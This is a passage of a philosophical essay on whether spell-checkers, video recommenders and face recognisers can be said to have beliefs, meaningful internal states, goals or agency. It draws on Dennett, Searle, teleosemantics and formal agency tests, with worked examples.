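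Dennett accepts that the intentional stance works imperfectly, even with people, and that it fails when a mind malfunctions. But the spell-checker is working exactly as designed, and where the mental and design descriptions disagree, the design description is right. The case is less clear for a neural corrector, which may well leave a name alone after "Ms". An engineer has no table of slips to consult and so can predict less from the design stance, and the mental description is right more often.

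### Agents and devices

Dennett left the comparison between stances informal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a version of it into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two hypotheses. A device follows rules of the form "given this input, do that". An agent has a goal and usually picks the action that serves it best. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

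P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and D is the same average over all the devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this setting, an agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device responds only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion devices, including one that follows the walls.

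Suppose the triangle is already heading right and makes ten more moves to the right through empty cells, towards the red balloon and away from the other three. An agent that wants the red balloon has a 1/11 chance of making the best move ten times in a row, averaged over all possible error rates. The observer did not know in advance which balloon it wanted, so A is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. The triangle faced the same situation each time, and a device has a 1/286 chance of making ten identical moves, averaged over all the ways it might respond to that situation. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 87%.

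The answer depends heavily on which goals the observer considers possible. With a hundred possible goals instead of four, 99 of them in other directions, A would be 1/1,100 and the same ten moves would give a probability of only 21%. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, and they call their definition of agency "relative" in their subtitle. They also found that a triangle that changes its goal halfway can still count as an agent if such changes are rare.

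They suggest that simpler hypotheses should start with more weight, and that each extra bit in a hypothesis's description should halve that weight. To apply this to the spell-checker with invented numbers, suppose the agent hypothesis, "it wants the word the writer meant", takes 30 bits fewer to state than the device hypothesis, which consists of the program's rules and scores. The agent hypothesis then starts out about a billion times as probable. Suppose also that each hypothesis gives a probability of 99% to the output it predicts and 1% to the alternative. On common typos the two hypotheses predict the same output, so the odds don't change. On each rare surname only the device hypothesis is right, and the odds shift towards it by a factor of 99. After four surnames the agent hypothesis still has a probability of 92%, but after five it has 10%. The real numbers would be very hard to establish.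 A full dictionary takes far more than 30 bits to write down, but an agent that knows which word a writer meant would need a vocabulary too.

The length of the descriptions also explains why some machines invite talk of goals more than others. Orseau and colleagues contrast three of Dennett's examples:

- A falling stone might "want to reach the ground", but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is simpler.
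- A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.
- For a game-playing computer they take the policy network of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. As a device it is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" takes four words.

Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance, the main alternative to a mental description for narrow systems. Their argument may seem to make agents of face recognisers and most modern recommenders too, since these are also large networks. But "it ranks videos by how long I'll probably watch" is nearly as short as "it wants me to keep watching", and the two can make different predictions. In the hypothetical video app described earlier, a recommender that wanted the viewer to keep watching would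 show documentaries, which lead to more viewing in total, while one that ranks by watch time on the current visit would show thrillers. The mental description fits better if reinforcement learning has trained the recommender on total watch time.

### Beliefs that update consistently

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check the system's internal workings instead of comparing predictions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of acting for rewards without seeing the full state of the world.) The observer treats each internal state as standing for a belief. Each input must then move the system to a state that stands for the belief given by Bayes' theorem, and each output must be the best action given the current belief and the goal.

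Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the machine's probability that something hidden in the world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine is "certain" of condition 2, and it takes action 1. According to the model of the world that the interpretation assigns to the machine, the two conditions are now equally likely. The machine then receives an input that comes up 20% of the time in condition 1 and 60% of the time in condition 2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of condition 1 is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's own rule, which doesn't refer to a hidden condition, computes 15 / (6m + 20) − 1/2 from the current number m. For m = 0, the result is also 0.25.

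A system can pass Biehl and Virgo's check and still be wrong about everything, because its beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. For example, the simple spell-checker's treatment of Ms Teh could fit a consistent belief that nobody has that name. But the check also requires exact Bayesian updating, which people rarely manage, so failing it is weak evidence that a system has no beliefs. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one possible formal account of agency, and say that other notions of an agent may require neither rationality nor beliefs.

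### Every system has some interpretation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) found in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that an observer can describe any system as acting rationally towards some goal, given some beliefs, if only in a trivial way.

In this framework, the observer attributes to the system a goal and a picture of its environment, which need not be accurate. The goal is an event called success, and the system counts as rational if it does whatever makes success most likely to happen at least once. The observer can fit such a description to any system that always gives the same output in the same circumstances. If a spell-checker turns "Teh" into "The", for example, the observer can attribute to it the belief that any other output would make success permanently impossible. Given that belief, writing "The" is the only rational choice. The observer can do the same for every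 other output, which gives a set of beliefs and a goal that fit the program's behaviour perfectly.

McGregor and colleagues prove that some such description makes a system's actual behaviour uniquely best if and only if the system is deterministic. A system that behaves randomly can still be interpreted trivially, as "believing" that nothing it does affects its chances of success, which makes all its actions equally rational.

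McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It counts against the hope that an observer could identify agents by some distinctive behaviour, and they name the method of Orseau and colleagues as one that has to meet this challenge. Some researchers look instead at causes, such as how a system came to behave as it does.

The result rules out one version of the view. If having beliefs only meant that some description in terms of beliefs and goals fits the behaviour, then every spell-checker and every stone would have beliefs, and we would learn nothing about either by saying so. We would also have no way to choose between rival descriptions. One observer could say that the spell-checker wants to help the writer and another that it wants to embarrass her, and both descriptions could fit everything it does if each included suitably strange beliefs.

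### Descriptions that add predictive power

Dennett foresaw a problem of this kind. He imagined someone saying that the lectern in his lecture hall believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. The intentional stance then predicts, correctly, that the lectern will not move. Dennett answered that we already knew it would not move and had chosen its beliefs and desires to match, so the description adds no predictive power. McCarthy also excludes such cases, because he prefers the smaller of two sets of beliefs that account for a machine's behaviour equally well, and so ascribes no beliefs to a stone that does nothing.

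This reply succeeds against the trivial interpretations. To write one down, an observer must already know what the system would do in every situation, so it can't tell her anything new. By contrast, a user can conclude from a few corrections that the program believes she meant "the", and then use that to predict how it will handle typos she has never made before. McGregor and colleagues largely agree. They doubt that the trivial beliefs in their framework would ever be a fruitful explanation, and they say the framework still lacks something crucial, a way to tell better attributions from worse ones. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on what a system can remember or compute.

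But the reply depends on what the mental description is compared with, and for most narrow systems the engineer's description already predicts well. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Dennett, suggested a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. "It wants food" unifies them. A thermostat has one mechanism that explains every time it closes the switch, so attributing a desire to it would unify nothing further.

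By that standard, mental descriptions work poorly for the simple spell-checker, since a single scoring rule covers both the typo and the surname. They also work poorly for the face recogniser. A guard who believed that a visitor was on the watchlist would become less sure after learning how few visitors are on it, but the recogniser's alerts depend only on the similarity score and the threshold. Mental descriptions work much better for a chess program. An opponent who can't calculate the program's scores gains little from knowing that it picks the move with the highest one, but he can use "it will protect its rook" to predict what it will do.

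Recommender systems are harder to classify under this view, because users can't calculate the scores that determine their feeds. "It thinks I like baking" correctly predicts more baking videos, but so does "it shows me things like the ones I've played". The second description also predicts that a user who falls asleep while the app plays football until morning will be shown more football.

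## Whether their internal states mean anything apart from their users

A belief is always about something. When a copy-editor believes that a writer meant "the", her belief is about the writer and a word. A user can often predict what a spell-checker will do by attributing the same belief to it, but the prediction would be correct even if nothing inside the program were about words or writers. Many critics of the intentional stance therefore ask what, if anything, gives a program's internal states their meaning.

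A road sign that reads "Leeds 40" is about Leeds only because people use those marks that way, so its meaning is derived. A driver's thought that Leeds is 40 miles away seems different, because it is about Leeds whether or not anyone else interprets it. Philosophers say the thought has original meaning. Most would agree that the words a spell-checker displays have derived meaning. The dispute is about the numbers inside these programs, such as the embedding that a face recogniser computes from a photograph.

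### Searle's case that people lend all the meaning

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that any meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. He used McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs to show what goes wrong when researchers forget this. Searle thought that a "hunk of metal on the wall" was not a candidate for real beliefs, which are true or false depending on how the world is, and can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He added that if thermostats had beliefs, so would most other machines in the room, and a science of the mind could no longer distinguish things that have minds from things that don't.

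Searle admitted that he was asserting this rather than arguing for it. He held that any theory of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. McCarthy would reject that starting point. He also ascribed beliefs less freely than Searle suggests, since he could find none to ascribe to a car.

Searle explained why people talk about machines as if they had mental states. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because we made it for our own purpose and we extend our mental states to our tools. The explanation fits a spell-checker well. The writer wants the message to say "the", the program helps her get that result, and she describes the program as if it wanted the result too.

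His main argument is a thought experiment called the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives symbols of certain shapes. To the people outside, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs such a program, running the program can't be enough for understanding.

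The Chinese room thought experiment can be adapted to a spell-checker. Suppose a woman who reads no English has a list of 100,000 strings and the tables that Kernighan and colleagues' program used. When given "acress", she finds that it isn't on the list, looks for listed strings one change away, multiplies the numbers in the tables, and writes down "acres". She doesn't know what an acre is, and she doesn't need to know that the strings are words.

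Searle argues that a program has syntax but no semantics, because it has rules for handling symbols by their shape but nothing that makes the symbols stand for anything. In a later version of the argument, he supported this by pointing out that the same formal system can have endless different interpretations. For example, recommenders and face recognisers can both compare two embeddings by taking their inner product. Someone who found the lists (0.60, 0.80) and (0.92, 0.38) on a scrap of paper could calculate their inner product, 0.856, but could not tell whether it measured how much a viewer would like a film or how much two faces looked alike.

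A codebreaker with enough text might be able to work out what a message means, since most simple ciphers have only one sensible solution once the message is a few dozen letters long. Similarly, a complete network with a million photographs might make sense only as a face recogniser. But the photographs are evidence about what the program is connected to, and Searle was discussing only its formal rules.

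### Two replies to the Chinese room

According to the "systems reply", the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese. Searle also thinks the reply would make the stomach a candidate for understanding, because we can describe a stomach as processing information. Defenders can respond that a system running in the man's head might understand things he does not. But they still need a reason to think it does, and Searle points out that they can't just cite the correct answers, because the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough.

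The "robot reply" matters more for a face recogniser, which usually gets its input from a camera. According to this reply, a program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see and move. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from a television camera, and some of the symbols he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He also notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding, since the reply adds causal connections with the world.

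Searle accepts that a machine could think. He regards brains as machines, and says an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denies only that running a program could be enough for thought, whatever the hardware.

### McDermott's warning about names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers in his own field for giving their routines names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and wrote that a researcher who uses them assumes what he is supposed to show, and may fool himself most of all. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the routine "G0034" instead and see if he can convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counts wishful mnemonics among the common fallacies in thinking about AI,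 according to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

Suppose a recommender's code contains a list called "user_interests". If a programmer changes the name to "G0034" throughout, the feed will stay the same. The list may still be about the user's interests, but we would need a reason other than its name to think so.

### How a state could acquire meaning from its history

The Chinese room is about understanding, but a state might mean something even if nobody understands it. A honeybee's dance is about where the flowers are, although the bee presumably doesn't know that it means this. Philosophers often start from biological functions to explain such cases, an approach called teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that teleosemantics is not usually a theory of how we understand meanings.

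A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. Hearts have this function without anyone having assigned it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can say that it is failing.

Teleosemantics uses functions of this kind to explain how a state can be wrong. A simpler theory, on which a state stands for whatever causes it, can't explain this. If someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat, the paper helped cause her "cat" state. On the simpler theory, that state must then stand for cats or crumpled paper, so she has made no mistake. Likewise, if a face recogniser's "match" state stood for whatever caused it, matching two strangers would not be an error.

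Fred Dretske's solution starts with indicators. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that nothing else, such as a squirrel, rings doorbells in the neighbourhood. Learning can give an indicator a function. Suppose a dog learns to run to the door when it hears its owner's car. Learning links a state in the dog's brain to running because that state indicates the car. The state then has the function of indicating the owner's car, so the dog has made a mistake if a neighbour's car triggers it.

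This sounds a lot like what happens in a trained network, whose internal states come to affect its outputs because doing so improved its results. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein survey theories of representation and argue that the training of large language models counts as a selection process of the relevant kind. But Dretske's definition is strict. If a state must never occur without its condition during learning, a face recogniser that makes even a few errors in training does not qualify. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that animals would meet this requirement often enough either.

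Ruth Millikan explains what an internal state means by looking at whatever uses it, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving helped past beavers only when there was danger. It can keep that meaning even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as real alarms were frequent enough for diving to be worthwhile. On this approach, a high similarity score for two photographs would mean that they show the same person, because a high score seems to have helped during training only when they did.

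Nicholas Shea's later version combines functions with information. In 2007, he added a requirement that a state carry information about what it stands for. In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a system has the function of producing an outcome if it does so reliably in varied circumstances and if evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. An internal state then stands for a condition if corresponding to that condition helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. For a face recogniser, the outcome might be to place photographs of one person close together despite changes in lighting and age. If one of its states tracked the distance between the eyes, and this helped explain the recogniser's success, the state would stand for that distance. Under Shea's version, individual steps inside the system therefore have meanings, as does its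 final output, but we have to find out how the network works before we can say what those meanings are.

### A credit score and the role of designers

Teleosemantics tries to explain original meaning in terms of functions, without presupposing anyone's thoughts. A face recogniser poses a problem for this account because the people who train it have aims, whereas natural selection has none. A laptop's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor only because its designers intended that. If a network's functions also come from its designers' intentions, then so do its meanings, and those meanings are derived.

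In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) discuss this difficulty using an imagined program called SmartCredit, which rates loan applicants. Suppose it classes an applicant as "high risk". No programmer wrote down a definition of high risk for it, and nobody can read one off its weights. Cappelen and Dever still think the output can be about risk. They adapt the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers to a person because of a history that leads back to that person, even if most of what speakers believe about her is false. On their account, SmartCredit's training on past borrowers similarly ties its output to the property of being high risk.

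This would explain how the program can make mistakes. SmartCredit might rate a reliable applicant as high risk because she resembles past defaulters. If training has tied "high risk" to risk itself, that output is false, even though the program ran exactly as it should. The output would be true if "high risk" meant only "resembles past defaulters".

But the training records will contain mistakes too. Suppose a clerk has labelled some reliable borrowers as high risk. If the output stands for the property that all the labelled borrowers share, that property may only be that a clerk labelled them that way, and then the reliable applicant's rating might not be an error. We could instead say that the output stands for the property that the people who prepared the records had in mind. This gives the right answer about the applicant, but it makes the meaning depend on human intentions again.

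Cappelen and Dever don't claim to refute a sceptic who says that the program means nothing. A review of their book, *Making AI Intelligible*, points out that it builds on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human statements. Searle could agree that they seem to, but say this is because people read them that way.

Human involvement in training doesn't prove Searle right. A parent may teach a child the word "dog" by picking examples and correcting mistakes, but we don't conclude that the child's thoughts about dogs have only derived meaning. A defender of teleosemantics can say the same of a network, since people choose the photographs and the objective but not the states that training produces. The comparison is imperfect because the child already had meaningful thoughts before the lesson, while a network usually starts from random weights.

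Another objection is to making meaning depend on history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses an imaginary creature that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and is physically identical to a human being. It has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so teleosemantics implies that its states mean nothing, which many people find hard to believe. The software equivalent would be a file of random numbers that happened to be identical to the weights of a trained face recogniser. Both files would give the same score to every pair of photographs, but on this theory only the trained one would contain states with meaning. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use meaning to explain what a system does, because the difference in meaning makes no difference to the behaviour.

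### When a face recogniser matches two strangers

Suppose an office gate compares each visitor's face with staff photographs and opens if the similarity score is at least 0.80. A stranger scores 0.86 against an accountant's photograph and gets in. The company would call this an error, but Searle would say it is an error only by the company's standard. The program did the arithmetic correctly and opened the gate because the score was above the threshold, as it was designed to do.

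Teleosemantics takes another standard from the network's training, which required two photographs of the same person to be closer to each other than to anybody else's by, say, 0.05 on the similarity scale. If a new photograph of the accountant scores 0.95 against the stored one, the network has met this standard, because the stranger's 0.86 is 0.09 lower. The false match then results from the threshold, which somebody at the company chose. With a threshold of 0.90, the same network would have kept the stranger out and let the accountant in.

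But suppose the accountant has grown a beard and now scores only 0.82, lower than a stranger scores against the same photograph. No threshold could fix this, because any threshold that admits the accountant also admits the stranger. The network has failed at the task that training improved, whatever the company wants from its gate.

So "the system got it wrong" can describe two different failures. If only the threshold is at fault, the error is relative to what people want. But if the network puts the faces in the wrong order, teleosemantics gives us some reason to call the error the system's own. That reason depends on whether training can set a standard independently of the people who chose the objective and labelled the photographs.

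### A person, a face or a pattern of pixels

Even if the network's state does stand for something, it is hard to say what. A high similarity score could mean that the images show the same person, that they show faces with the same visible features, or just that they contain certain patterns of pixels. In ordinary use, all three are usually true, but not always. The accountant might have an identical twin with the same visible features, or a stranger might get a high score by wearing glasses with a certain printed pattern.

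| Who is at the gate | If the score stands for a person | If it stands for visible facial features | If it stands for a pattern of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant's twin | Error | Correct | Correct |
| A stranger in misleading glasses | Error | Error | Correct |

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in frogs for decades. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly but can also be a pellet flicked past it. The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if the state in its brain means "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor argued that natural selection can't decide between the two, because snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were equally good for frogs in a pond where these were the same objects. If the state means one or the other only because we prefer to describe it that way,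 the theory has not explained original meaning. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* credits this objection with a leading role in persuading philosophers that the whole approach might fail.

Defenders usually begin by pointing out that selection depends on causes. Hearts always thump when they pump, but only the pumping helped anyone survive. This rules out features that merely accompany the useful one. It doesn't decide the frog's case, however, because the frog got its food by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both features helped. Defenders then disagree about the next step:

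- Millikan says that the state means "frog food", because the frog's feeding system benefited only when there was food in front of it. The frog was wrong about the pellet.
- Karen Neander says that a state stands for what the system has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for doing so. The state means something small, dark and moving, and the frog was right about the pellet. It would still be wrong if brain damage made it snap at an experimenter's hand.
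- Nicholas Agar combines the two and says that the state means "small, dark, moving food".

Neander also rejects the suggestion that the state stands only for light on the frog's retina, because the frog's visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. The same reasoning would rule out pixels as what the face recogniser's state stands for, because the network responds to pixels as a means of responding to faces.

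The choice between faces and people is less clear. Millikan's approach favours people, since a high score helped in training only when the photographs showed the same person. Neander's could favour either. The network can't tell the accountant from his twin, which may suggest faces. But the person in front of a camera causes the image that the network receives, whereas a fly's nutritional value has no effect on the image in the frog's eye. We could therefore say that the network responds to people by responding to faces, and Neander's rule would then favour people too.

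Dretske tried to solve a related problem by appealing to learning. He argued that if an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, its state cannot stand for any fixed list of signals. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the animal dies, because learning ends then. For a face recogniser, the list is often complete much earlier, when the developers stop training it and deploy it.

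Some philosophers accept that the meaning of such simple states is partly indeterminate. This seems reasonable for a frog, but it creates a problem for the gate. If there is no fact about whether the network's state stands for a person or a face, there is also no fact about whether it was wrong to match the twin. The company doesn't have this problem, because it knows it wanted to admit only the accountant. Where the company's standard is this much clearer than anything we can find in the network, Searle's view is simpler. Philosophers also disagree about how successful the general approach has been. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three people with ties to the philosophy department at Rutgers University treated the approach's failure as accepted wisdom, while the post's author thought it had made important progress.

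### A dictionary and a trained corrector

The two views agree about the simplest spell-checker. Its dictionary contains "giraffe" because someone put it there, and the entry stands for an English word because people use it that way. No selection or training gave the entry a function of its own. When the program changes "Dear Ms Teh" to "Dear Ms The", "Teh" is missing from its list, so the program isn't wrong about anything. The developers made the mistake when they wrote a rule that treats missing words as typos.

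The program by Kernighan and colleagues is harder to classify. It computed its table of slips from its own corrections, without anyone typing the table in. But it received no feedback on whether those corrections were right, so good results played no part in which numbers it kept. On theories that require selection for success, the table has only the function the programmers gave it.

A neural corrector is the best candidate of the three for having internal states that mean something apart from its users. Suppose that, during training on pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, it develops an internal state that occurs when a word is somebody's name and stops it from changing the word. Training kept the state because it reduced errors. No programmer created it, and perhaps nobody knows it exists. If the state then fails to occur and the corrector changes "Ms Teh" to "Ms The", a defender of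 teleosemantics can say that the corrector has misrepresented a name as a typo. Whether real networks develop such states is an empirical question.

Cappelen and Dever draw a similar contrast between a network and a hand-written program that tests whether a number is prime. We can read the program's code and see how its steps relate to being prime. We can't find out what a network's output is about by reading its weights, so we have to look elsewhere, for instance at how it was trained. Searle would say this difference doesn't matter. In principle, the woman in the room could do a neural corrector's arithmetic by hand and end up with "the" without knowing that it was a word.

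### Why meaning would not supply wanting

A map of Leeds represents the city's streets, and it can be wrong, for instance if it shows a bridge that no longer exists. But it doesn't want anyone to reach the station. Its meaning is derived, which means it comes from the people who make and use the map. Even if the map had original meaning, independent of any person, it still wouldn't want anything.

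An example from Anscombe shows what is missing. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both include butter and the man has bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to match the world, while a desire, like the shopping list, is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

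The scores in narrow systems mostly resemble the detective's list. If a recommender predicts that a viewer will watch for nine minutes and he leaves after four, the mistake is in the prediction, and training will correct the system's predictions. The prediction itself does nothing to make the viewer stay longer. The same is true of a spell-checker's estimate that someone meant "the", or of a face recogniser's similarity score. If any part of a recommender is like a shopping list, it is more likely to be the part that uses the predictions to choose what to show.

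In David Papineau's version of teleosemantics, a desire is for whatever effect it has the biological purpose of producing. A desire counts as a desire for food because desires of that type led our ancestors to get food. On this account, a recommender would have a desire only if training had kept one of its states because that state brought about some result in the world, such as viewers coming back the next day. A system that learns by reinforcement from the results of its own recommendations might have a state of this kind, but there is no obvious one in a system that only learns to predict from past records.

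Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar division for large language models. They find strong evidence that these models represent the world, but argue that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, for which they consider the evidence inconclusive. A face recogniser shows much less evidence of such dispositions than a chatbot, because it computes the similarity of two photographs in the same way whether the gate then opens or stays shut.

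## The view that wanting and intending need agency, which comes in degrees

Many philosophers and computer scientists hold that only agents want or intend anything. An agent is, roughly, something that acts to achieve goals. On this view, agency comes in degrees, and "the feed wants me to keep watching" can be literally true only if the feed is an agent.

The case for degrees starts from a problem with all-or-nothing definitions of agency. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, compares a narrow definition with a broad one. The narrow one, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, requires beliefs and desires to cause an action in the right way. Longin thinks no current AI system meets it, because the states of these systems have only the meaning that people give them. The broad one, from Barandiaran and two colleagues, requires a system to act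 according to its own norms, and is close to the conditions he gave at the IVADO symposium. Longin argues that every AI system meets it, since each has a programmed goal. Neither definition would then separate a spell-checker from a humanoid robot.

Longin's argument about the broad definition is weak, because a goal that a programmer supplies is not obviously a norm of the system's own. But there are other reasons to want an intermediate account of agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. For example, a dog digging for a bone probably isn't reflecting on its reasons, but its behavior is still unlike a stone rolling downhill.

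Chai and Railton suggest describing each system by a profile of how far it has each of several capacities. A sponge larva has a low profile. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is a limited kind of agent.

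### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2024) proposes five dimensions of agency and gives minimal examples of each. His definitions can be applied to spell-checkers, recommenders and face recognisers, though he doesn't discuss them.

In Dung's minimal sense, a system is goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. He follows Dennett in holding that a system has a goal when attributing the goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program counts as goal-directed, but a pocket calculator doesn't because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. Dung uses "goals", "wants" and "preferences" interchangeably here, so any goal-directed system has preferences in at least this minimal sense.

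A higher level of goal-directedness depends on how the system selects its behaviour. Suppose a woman takes a longer road to work because it passes a bakery whose bread she likes. If she hears that the bakery has closed and takes the shorter road the next morning, she is using what psychologists call goal-directed control. She combines her knowledge of where each road leads with a separate judgement of what is worth reaching. Under habitual control, she would have learned only that the bakery road was a good one to take, and would need some disappointing walks to unlearn it.

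Autonomy is the ability to function without somebody deliberately triggering the system. Animals have this ability, but a chatbot that waits for a prompt doesn't. High autonomy also requires the system to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in, and to be able to develop goals they did not give it.

Efficacy depends on how much human help the system's goal-directed behaviour needs to affect the world. A system has none if it only gives information to a person, who then acts on it. It has some if it acts while a person supervises, and a lot if it acts on the physical world without supervision.

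Dung holds that planning requires at least a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning the system has learned to do things because they make something else possible later. Reinforcement learning can produce this sensitivity because it optimizes for total reward over many steps. Dung rates a system higher on planning when its plans are longer and more coherent.

Dung's last dimension is intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to qualify.

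| | Spell-checker | Recommender | Face recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness** | None or borderline | Borderline if it ranks by predicted responses; minimal or better if it learned from long-term rewards | None or borderline |
| **Autonomy** | Low: it responds to typing | Low: it responds when someone opens the app | Low, though one attached to a street camera needs nobody to prompt it |
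| **Efficacy** | None if it underlines words; low if it replaces them | None if it lists videos; low if it plays the next one itself | None if it lists faces for an examiner; high if it opens a gate, provided that this counts as goal-directed |
| **Planning** | None | None, or minimal with reinforcement learning | None |
| **Intentionality** | None | None | None |

The entries for goal-directedness are the least certain. Dung says the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model's behaviour is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. If so, we could also attribute to a face recogniser the goal of matching faces accurately. But the recogniser does nothing to bring about a match or to keep one, which makes it more like the calculator.

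The table also shows why a single score for agency would be misleading. Even bacteria have minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, but a machine can have some of these without the others. For example, the recogniser at an office gate affects the physical world more than any feed does, but it is a poor candidate for having a goal.

### Crook's profile of a video recommender

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rates one system in detail on eight dimensions. The system is a neural network that chooses videos on a platform like YouTube, and its developers trained it with reinforcement learning to maximise the time users spend watching.

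| Dimension | Crook's rating | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Training fitted all its actions to one measurable objective |
| Structural coherence | High | Training adjusted the whole network together, so its parts work towards the same objective |
| Learning | Fairly good | It learns long-term strategies from sparse data, but needs more examples than an animal and can't generalise to other tasks |
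| Flexibility | Moderate to high | It adapts to each user and to a changing catalogue, but can't invent new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Low to moderate | It runs without supervision, but only in response to users |
| Temporal coherence | Low to moderate | It can evaluate and carry out sequences of recommendations, but has no lasting memory |
| Reflexivity | Very poor | It has no means of reflecting on its goals |
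| Embodiment | Very poor | It has no body to move or keep going |

Crook plots this profile on a chart beside those of a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot. He calls the values rough estimates, so we can't use them to measure how much more of an agent the recommender is than the robot. But the chart does illustrate his claim that the recommender has an unusual combination of strengths and weaknesses.

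He thinks this combination makes such systems hard to recognise as agents. People tend to see agency in things that have bodies, move by themselves and persist over time, and a feed has few of these features. People also make the opposite error. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people readily treat moving geometric figures as agents. Whether a feed or a chatbot looks like an agent is therefore weak evidence of whether it is one.

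Crook doesn't adequately support the high rating for goal-directedness. He defines goal-directedness as reliably bringing about particular states of affairs in varied contexts, but he bases the rating on the system's training, which maximised an objective. A face recogniser is also trained on a single objective. To find out whether a recommender is directed at watch time, we would need to know what it does when the way to increase watch time changes.

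### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have adapted its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may reduce the flow of water very well, but it is not an agent because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

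Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese, so that it is on the left 90% of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays put but the ice makes it slip three times out of four. A mouse that switches in both cases is responding to where its choices lead. One that always went right would have got the cheese just as often under the original conditions, so its success there could not show that it was after the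 cheese.

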